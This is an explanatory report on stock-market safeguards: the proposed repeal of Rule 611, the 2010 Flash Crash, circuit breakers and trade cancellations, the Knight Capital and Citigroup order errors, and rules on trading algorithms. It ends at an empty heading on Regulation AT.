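On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611 and the ban on quotes that match or cross another exchange's prices. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005, when it passed three to two.

The SEC argues mainly that the rule is expensive. Because traders must respect the best automated price on every exchange, they have to connect to all of them, directly or indirectly, even those with hardly any business. About eight exchanges traded these shares in 2005. Now 17 do, and three more have been approved. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to every exchange spends about $5.7 million a year on data and connections. Institutional investors complained that the rule made brokers chase small quotes on distant exchanges instead of using their judgement about a large order. A broker may have to buy 100 shares elsewhere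 before completing a big trade, which can reveal what the client is doing.

After repeal, investors would rely on their broker's duty of "best execution", which is to seek the best reasonable terms for a customer. Participants at the SEC's public discussions in 2025 disagreed about whether that is enough, and one view was that the duty is "neither enforced nor enforceable". Basar (2026), in *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*, reported a related concern in September about the national best bid and offer, the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges. These prices also affect people who never trade on an exchange, because dealers use them as a reference for trades elsewhere (National Law Review, *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule*, 2026).

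The rule was still in force in late October 2026. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that a senior SEC official had just said it would likely end in the first quarter of 2027. The decision may rest with two people, Atkins and Mark Uyeda, who have been the only members of the five-seat Commission since 2 October (National Law Review, *Regulatory Update and Recent SEC Actions*, 2026).

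Repeal would end the legal disadvantage of quoting by hand, because automated quotes would no longer be protected either. It would probably not bring back many human quotes. In 2006, a specialist who took ten seconds to answer was competing with machines that took about one second, and machines now respond in microseconds. Repeal could matter more to an exchange that wanted to hold auctions every tenth of a second, since it would no longer have to show that its quotes were immediate.

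## The Flash Crash of 2010: automatic pauses and cancelled trades

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost 573 points (about 5.5%) in five minutes and regained 543 in the next minute and a half. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) gave these figures to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. Regulators afterwards expanded the use of automatic halts when prices move too far and the rules for cancelling trades made at absurd prices.

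### The sale of 75,000 contracts

The most detailed account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time the total value of offers to buy E-minis had dropped to less than half its morning level.

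At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Lincoln Daily News named it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took. The staffs described what followed:

- From 2:32, high-frequency traders and other short-term traders probably bought most of the first contracts. The high-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300.
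- Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders, who rarely hold anything for long, sold about 2,000 of these. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
- Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than before.
- At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. After it resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
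- At about 2:51, the program finished selling.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, the program sells 9,000, even if no new buyers want to keep them.

The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time, its traders entered some orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. If someone had also set a minimum price on 6 May, the program would have stopped selling when the market fell below it.

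### Five seconds on the futures exchange

Stop orders made the last part of the fall much faster. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop order, which triggers another sale. Duffy (2010), of the exchange operator CME Group, told the Senate that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. According to a letter from CME Group, the last six points took five milliseconds.

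The exchange's software was designed to detect such cascades. During the pause no trades took place, but traders could still send, change and cancel orders. The market reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

During the five-second pause, a person could notice that trading had stopped but would hardly have had time to find out why. Most of the new buying orders probably came from programs, or from people who had already decided to buy. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return, and the timing fits, but we can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without the pause. The recovery did not depend on the big seller stopping. By 2:45 its program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, and it sold the rest while the price was rising.

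### Shares at a penny

No common pause took effect across the share exchanges, because the market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, which was down 9.2% at its lowest. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their systems when prices moved too far so that staff could look at the situation. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, people at these firms asked whether the price data were wrong, how much their firm had already lost, and whether something terrible had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their shares.

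Each pause was a reasonable precaution, but together they removed many buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Market orders to sell then went to whatever offers to buy were left. Often these were *stub quotes*, prices such as one cent that dealers post to meet a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had opened above $40, traded at a cent. Schapiro thought human involvement would probably have prevented such trades.

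The NYSE did have people involved, through the Liquidity Replenishment Points that switched a share to a manual auction, but orders could still go to other markets. An analysis by CME Group shows that the NYSE slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10 and the one-cent trade happened less than two minutes later on another market. Procter & Gamble also reached its low after the NYSE slowed trading in it. 3M had already hit its low before the NYSE's pause, so the pause can't explain that fall. CME Group had an interest in drawing attention to the share exchanges. Schapiro reported that some people thought the NYSE's mechanism had attracted buyers.

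More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### The argument over the cause

The official report traced the chain of events to the fund company's selling program. CME Group replied that the sale was proper and probably hadn't set off the plunge, which it blamed on worry about the news. The report's own figures partly support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net. The program sold 35,000 of those, and it made more than half of its total sales during the recovery. Still, 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes was a lot for a market that had already lost most of its buyers.

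Kirilenko, an economist who had worked at the CFTC, and his co-authors studied the exchange's records of who made each trade on 6 May and the three days before. Their emphasis changed as they revised the paper. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the 2014 version, they explained that these traders contributed by trading just ahead of slower participants, who then got worse prices. In the abstract of the final version, published in 2017, they wrote that the trading pattern of the high-frequency traders they had identified "did not change when prices fell".

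That finding means that these traders didn't panic, but also that they didn't buy more when buyers were needed. They normally hold a few thousand contracts at most, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Arbitrage (trading on price gaps between futures and shares) normally spreads a big sale over both markets. They argue that this arbitrage broke down on 6 May, so the futures market had to absorb more of the selling.

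In 2015 US prosecutors brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. According to Encyclopedia.pub, just before the crash he had placed orders for thousands of E-minis that he planned to cancel. Placing such fake orders, known as spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, so his orders at most contributed to this one.

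In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence fits that view best. A large sale, nervous investors, traders who hold only small positions and firms that withdrew all at once each made the fall worse. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because the afternoon can't be rerun with one of them removed.

### How the halts work

In June 2010 the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) describes a flaw in this design. A single mistaken trade far from the market price could trigger the pause, and apparent mistakes halted trading in Intel, Citigroup and Cisco within months.

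The replacement, called Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades at absurd prices. The SEC approved it in May 2012 and announced it in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Each share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so if the average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the best offer to sell falls to $47.50 and stays there for 15 seconds without enough buyers, the exchange where the company is listed pauses trading for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and cheaper shares.

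The SEC also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker, which now depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 5,000, the limits the next day are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

A pause gives people time they don't have while prices are falling. In five minutes a trader can compare two data sources, look for news, work out what the firm owns and ask a manager whether to risk more money. Meanwhile the exchange collects orders, and it then reopens trading in the share with an auction at a single price. Nobody approves individual trades, but people can reconsider whether to trade and at what price. A common pause also makes sellers wait while buyers think. In 2010 firms paused separately, so sellers could keep selling.

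### 24 August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after a weekend of worry about China's economy. Before US share trading opened at 9:30, E-minis had fallen 5%, the most that the futures exchange allowed overnight, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). There were then 1,278 trading halts that morning.

Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate of about 85%, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 funds and similar products. On either count, each of these products was halted three or four times on average.

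An ETF usually stays close to the value of its basket because dealers buy the fund when it is cheaper than the basket and sell the underlying shares. That morning they often couldn't tell what the basket was worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that nearly half of the shares held by ETFs had not started trading at the NYSE's opening, because of safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophic fall. Without those prices, dealers held back from trading and the funds fell until they were halted. A fund could reopen five minutes later, still without those prices, and fall again.

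During the halts, people had time but lacked much of the information they needed. Halting a fund while the shares it holds still trade, or the reverse, can also stop dealers from bringing the two prices together. In 2017 the SEC approved a change that keeps a share paused on every exchange until its home exchange has reopened it, even if that takes longer than the usual pause.

### March 2020

The market-wide breaker avoids that weakness because it stops shares, funds, options and share-index futures together. It tripped four times as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time at the 7% level. On the first three days it tripped within about five minutes of the opening.

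The reopenings were orderly, but prices didn't always recover. The S&P 500 closed 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March. Investors were reacting to a real disaster, whereas most of the 2010 fall was reversed within minutes. A halt can stop a fall that feeds on itself, but it can't change the news people are reacting to. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the breaker had worked as intended, and the SEC made it permanent in 2022. But the exchanges were partly judging their own system, and there was no similar crisis without halts to compare with.

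One objection is that a halt can cause the fall it is meant to prevent, since investors who expect trading to stop may rush to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the level that triggers a halt, and found some support for it in market data.

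China's experience in January 2016 looks like a strong case of this. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day, so after the first halt, investors had only two percentage points left in which to sell. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. The US limits are further apart, which gives investors less reason to rush to sell after the first halt. In March 2020, the index never reached the second limit.

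### Cancelling trades

As the markets closed on 6 May 2010, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. According to Bloomberg Law, they cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Many of these had started as orders from ordinary investors.

People objected that the exchanges had chosen the 60% cutoff afterwards and had not explained it. If a share traded at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $16 had the trade cancelled and got the share back, but one who sold it for $17 lost $23 a share.

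Professional traders had a different complaint. A firm might have bought that share at $15 during the crash and sold it at $35 a few minutes later. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the firm would owe a share it no longer had and would have to buy one at about $40. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's lessons, in which the staffs concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. The risk of cancellation can therefore drive away buyers just when prices are lowest.

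In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that gave the exchanges less discretion over which trades to cancel. In an event involving 20 or more securities, they would cancel trades at least 30% from the reference price. Events involving fewer securities had lower thresholds. An investor who sold at 29% below the reference price in one of the larger events still had no remedy, but everyone could know the threshold beforehand.

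Time limits on cancelling trades also caused trouble. In June 2010, after an error credited some accounts with ten times too many US Bancorp preferred shares, investors traded them for three days at about $80 when they were worth about $800. The NYSE's rule required a decision by the start of the next trading day, so in July the exchange announced the trades would stand. Four days later it reinterpreted the rule and said it would cancel them.

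Since October 2022, US exchanges have generally been unable to cancel trades made within a share's price band during normal hours, so people now review mainly the cases where the bands fail or don't apply.

On 3 June 2024, a software fault produced wrong price bands for some NYSE-listed shares. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, which had been trading above $600,000, appeared to fall to $185.10. The NYSE halted trading in them and cancelled all trades at or below $603,718.30. Some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers had sent market orders to buy, apparently hoping to pay about $185, but when trading resumed they paid up to $741,971 a share. The NYSE refused to cancel those purchases, and Interactive Brokers took over many of them at a loss of about $48 million.

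## Knight Capital and Citigroup: automatic limits on orders before they leave the firm

A trading halt takes effect only after bad orders have reached the market. A broker can stop them earlier, but before 2011 some US brokers didn't try to. Only brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. The broker's computers slowed down fast trading firms, so some brokers let clients send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code. People in the industry called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way.

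The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites a press report that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading. A broker's letter to the SEC gave a range of 10% to 38%, so nobody seems to have known the precise figure. Naked access gave clients faster trading, lower fees and more secrecy for their strategies. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not know what its clients were doing.

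The SEC illustrated the danger with a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm had already briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers every broker with direct access to an exchange, whether the broker trades for clients or for itself. The broker's software has to check each order before it leaves, and block it if:

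- it would take the client, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size looks like a mistake, or it seems to duplicate an earlier order (the SEC's example is someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000)
- the law or an exchange's rules forbid it, for instance because trading in the share has halted

Some firms wanted to count only completed trades towards the limit. The SEC refused because unfilled orders can turn into trades quickly. Suppose a client has a $1 million limit, $900,000 of unfilled orders and no trades. If only trades counted, the client could send another $900,000 of orders and end up $800,000 over the limit. The rule requires the broker to block the second batch. A broker can count orders at less than their full value if it has a sound model of how many usually get filled.

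The financial checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a client can't loosen them. The broker can hand over some of the legal checks to a client that is a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but the original broker remains responsible for them. Several firms argued that exchanges should run the checks instead. The SEC welcomed exchange checks as an addition but still required brokers to run their own.

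Every year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The chief executive can put this certification in the same document as another annual certification that brokers already sign, according to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms.

The rule contains no dollar amounts. It requires controls to be "reasonably designed" and lets each broker pick its own limits, since a broker for ordinary savers needs different limits from one for high-frequency traders. A broker can therefore have every required check and still set the limits too high to stop many bad orders.

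### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the NYSE was starting a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its order router to take part. The router received a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence:

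1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted the shares already traded and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
2. The 2012 update reused the flag, a yes/no setting attached to orders, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
3. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
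4. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
5. At the open, seven servers worked correctly. Orders that reached the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending new orders because nothing told it that the customer's order was complete.
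6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so they began doing the same thing.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in response to 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of these companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the share price moved by more than 10%.

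Knight lost over $460 million on these positions. Over 45 minutes, that averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. Knight learned the full loss only when it closed the positions.

### What faster people could have prevented

Knight's staff had time to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. A second technician could have checked the servers at any time after the update, and people there had 89 minutes to read the emails. The SEC thought that either step could have prevented the event. The emails might have puzzled a reader, since they named a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, but 97 of them would have been a good reason to ask what they meant.

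Speed mattered once trading began, but a person reacting within minutes would still have prevented most of the loss. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open in the account where Knight's systems put trades they couldn't match to a customer's order. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the total to about $51 million.

The screen Knight's staff used to monitor the account didn't show its limit, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the router kept trading while the technology team looked for the problem.

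Only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit in the first second. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million on these positions would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses had grown in proportion to the positions.

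Knight did have some automatic controls. One of its trading groups had a system that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The router had a cap on how far an order's price could be from the market's, but it didn't apply to orders received before the open, which included all 212. Knight lacked a more useful control, one that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.

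Knight's own reviews had missed all this. In the first assessment, begun before the rule applied, compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Neither that assessment nor later reviews considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he had believed the controls complied.

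In the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about as much as it had lost every 70 seconds (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

No person at Knight approved its bad orders, but a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm confirmed the bad orders there before they went out, and had no deadline for doing so. Two UK regulators investigated the Citigroup case: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. This account comes mainly from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

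A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, the trader set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket was unavailable that morning, so the trader used the order entry system directly. The system had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,700 a unit, that made a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

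The trader checked the size before continuing, but looked at a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" blocks, which the trader could override, but 65 were "hard" blocks, which stopped that part of the order, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). One soft warning should have shown the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down.

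A second window then gave the number of remaining orders, 291, and their correct total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader confirmed | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
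| No control stopped | 42 | about $25 billion |

The bank sold only $1.4 billion of shares, because the trader had chosen a program that spreads a sale over the whole day. Within five minutes of the start of the sale, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The trader cancelled the rest of the order at 9:10:30. The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, a third of the rate at which Knight lost money.

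### What the confirmation did and did not catch

Neither window stopped any orders. A hard block stopped some before they reached the trading system, and the trader approved all the rest. The first window was nearly unreadable, but the second correctly showed a total some 3,400 times the intended one. The FCA doesn't explain why the trader accepted it. Perhaps someone who has just seen the expected number and dismissed a window full of warnings doesn't read the next one.

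The same trader eventually caught the mistake. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report, expecting it to show that the desk had a long position of $1.075 billion, which would gain if share prices rose. Instead it showed a short position of $800 million, which would lose if prices rose and was growing quickly. The report was based on the trades taking place, not on what the trader had typed. The trader was also reading it for information, whereas the earlier windows had been in the way of finishing a task.

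This case shows that a person's approval isn't enough on its own to keep typing errors from reaching the market. It is only one case, though, and confirmation windows may prevent many small mistakes that regulators never write notices about.

The people monitoring the trade didn't stop it either. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the order. That desk didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

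A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped all of its orders. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. Citigroup did block any single share order above $2 billion, but the average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed.

Another control suspended an order if the share's price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it in the next two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders.

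The regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total, more than it had lost on the trade. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, this was the authority's first action under its algorithmic trading rules. The authority had warned the firm repeatedly about its trading controls, and it also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. (EU law has testing duties too.)

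An internal audit in 2018 tested 19 controls on the trading desk, 16 of them manual. That year another desk lost $2.7 million after staff handled alerts in order of arrival rather than size and noticed one alert too late.

### Kill switches and layered limits

A person can operate a trading firm's kill switch, or software can trigger it when losses, positions or the number of orders pass a limit. The switch cancels open orders but can't undo completed trades, so the longer it takes to work, the more the firm may have to sell or buy back. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, mentions controls that halt a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior". These are automatic switches, which work without anyone having to find out what has gone wrong.

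Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket and succeeded about three and a half minutes after opening the risk report. At the average rate of loss, the delay cost around $12 million. The firm had people who could stop the trade, but they don't seem to have had a fast way to do it.

Firms now put limits at several points, so that one can stop what another misses. Citigroup's controls after its repairs are a good example:

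- When a trader enters a basket, the system cancels any single share order above $250 million, one-eighth of the old limit. It also cancels the whole basket if the total exceeds $4 billion.
- It blocks orders for more than 95% of the shares that usually trade in a day.
- Once selling begins, the trading system suspends orders in a share whose price has moved 5% since the order arrived.

Citigroup made these changes within eleven days of the error. Staff can release orders that the trading system suspends. Exchanges also have their own limits, and market-wide halts are the last safeguard.

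The $4 billion block would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but not a trader who typed one extra zero and tried to sell $580 million. The limit couldn't be much lower without blocking legitimate orders, since the client's order that morning was worth over $1 billion. To catch a $580 million mistake, the firm still relies largely on warnings that a trader can override, and on somebody checking how traders respond to them.

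FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine for a broker that, until July 2025, had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* appears to describe the same case. For shares above $50, the broker's price check allowed orders up to 5% away from the reference price, while the exchange's guideline for an obviously mistaken trade was 3%. An order to buy a $100 share at $104 would therefore have passed the broker's check, although the exchange might have treated the trade as an error.

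The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's own regulator, has brought similar cases. GTS Securities paid $100,000 in total. It had also set its price limits too wide, and for more than two years it had no written rules on when staff could override or switch off a control (FX News Group, *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders*). The broker SogoTrade paid $75,000 after missing its annual reviews from 2018 to 2024 (FX News Group, *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations*). Another firm could not explain how it had chosen its thresholds, and paid $84,375 as part of a $675,000 group of settlements (FindKnowDo, *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls*).

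Because the rule is about controls, regulators could act without waiting for any of these firms to lose hundreds of millions. But the fines are tiny compared with what a failure can cost, so fear of a loss like Knight's is probably a stronger reason for firms to spend money on limits. Even that fear has not been enough everywhere. In November 2026 the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls, after finding failures that had left banks with unintended positions and unnoticed gaps in monitoring (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

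## Rules for the people who write trading algorithms: FINRA, MiFID II and Regulation AT

Automatic limits such as those in the Market Access Rule can stop a bad order, but they don't prevent the mistake that produced it. Part of Knight Capital's loss came from a change that programmers made seven years earlier and never tested. After that loss, regulators in the United States and Europe paid more attention to how firms write, test and change their trading programs. The designer of a program in effect decides in advance on every order it will send. When nobody approves the orders, a regulator can at least require that the designer know the trading rules and that somebody test the program before it is used.

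FINRA made the people in charge of writing trading programs pass an exam. The EU regulated how firms test and supervise their programs. The CFTC proposed to register more trading firms and give its staff access to their code, then abandoned both ideas.

### FINRA's exam for developers

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) explains that some people who work on trading algorithms at brokerage firms must register as Securities Traders and pass the Series 57 exam, as ordinary traders do. The requirement took effect on 30 January 2017. It applies to people who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares or convertible bonds, and to those who supervise that work day to day. FINRA first put the requirement in a rule inherited from its predecessor, the NASD, and later moved it to its own Rule 1220.

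The person who designs a strategy and the person who codes it are often different people. A head trader may know exactly what the strategy should do without being able to read the code, while the programmer may not know which orders the law forbids. FINRA wanted every firm to have one or more registered people who together understood both sides well enough to judge whether the finished program followed the rules. Its examples show where it drew the line:

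- If one person designs the strategy, writes the code and makes the later changes, only that person has to register.
- If a head trader designs the strategy and a lead developer runs the team that builds it, both have to register. A junior developer on the team does not.
- Staff who connect the finished program to the firm's other systems, and test the connections, don't have to register.
- If a firm buys a program off the shelf and leaves it largely unchanged, only the people who monitor its performance have to register.
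- If a firm hires an outside company to build a program, the employee who directs the work has to register.

A program counts as an algorithm under the rule if it generates orders or decides how to route them, for instance by splitting a large order into small ones or by trading more when volume rises. A router that only passes on each customer's order whole does not count, and neither does software that only suggests trades. The selling program in the 2010 Flash Crash followed trading volume, as some algorithms on FINRA's list do, but the rule doesn't cover it because it sold futures.

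The rule might not have helped Knight much. Knight's router split customers' orders, so whoever led the work on it would have had to register. But the technician who missed the eighth server probably would not, because installing a program is not the same as designing it. FINRA wanted developers to have "a basic level of familiarity" with their firm's regulatory obligations. The exam isn't meant to test programming, and someone who passes it could still leave old code on a server. It is more likely to help with programs that work as designed but break a trading rule, such as one that places orders the trader intends to cancel.

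FINRA expected the registered people to influence everyone who worked under them. Each registered person also needs a registered supervisor. A lead developer's manager may be an engineer with no trading licence, so a firm can assign a supervisor from the trading side instead.

### How the EU regulates a program's whole life

MiFID II, a directive, is the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments. Its Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have suitable systems and risk controls, and makes brokers responsible for clients who trade through their connections. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details. The UK kept this standard after leaving the EU.

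RTS 6 requires a firm to employ enough people who understand its systems, its strategies, how to test them and what the law requires, but it sets no exam and lets the firm decide which skills those people need. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They must also be able to operate the kill switch or, at any time, reach someone who can.

A new algorithm goes through these stages:

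1. The firm tests it away from the live market, to check that it does nothing unintended and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm also checks that it communicates properly with the exchange's systems.
2. A person chosen by senior management authorises its use. Any substantial update needs the same authorisation, and the firm records who made the change, who approved it, when, and what it was.
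3. The firm sets limits on how many securities the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of exchanges it can use.
4. While it runs, the trader in charge and a separate risk team both monitor it. Alerts have to appear within five seconds of the event.
5. Every year the firm assesses its own compliance and tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the past six months. Senior management approves the resulting report, and the firm has to fix any deficiencies.

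The authorisation before launch approves the program rather than each order. It has no real-time deadline, so a new program can wait a week while somebody reads the test results. Knight had no written procedure for checking its 2012 update. RTS 6 would have required a review beforehand and a record of who did it.

RTS 6 also requires trading systems to count an algorithm's repeated trades and, after a set number, switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's old code had lost a similar control. Such a counter could have stopped the faulty server without anyone reading the warning emails.

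An alert within five seconds gives less protection than it may seem to. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, and an alert only starts the process of finding out what is wrong. The firm must therefore be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange immediately. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, something Knight's staff could not quickly work out.

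#### When a trader clicks to approve

Some firms might argue that they don't trade by algorithm, because a trader has to authorise the orders before they go out. They could base this argument on MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading, which refers to "limited or no human intervention".

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, rejects this argument. According to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the rules apply whenever a program sets an order's price, size or timing, even if a person then approves the order. They don't apply if the program only points out an opportunity and the trader then places the order without an algorithm.

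ESMA had good reason not to rely on a click, because the Citigroup trader had clicked to approve the mistaken sale. It now recommends that overriding a warning take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. It also expects that no trader can lift a hard block without a thorough review, even with a colleague's consent. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

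### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

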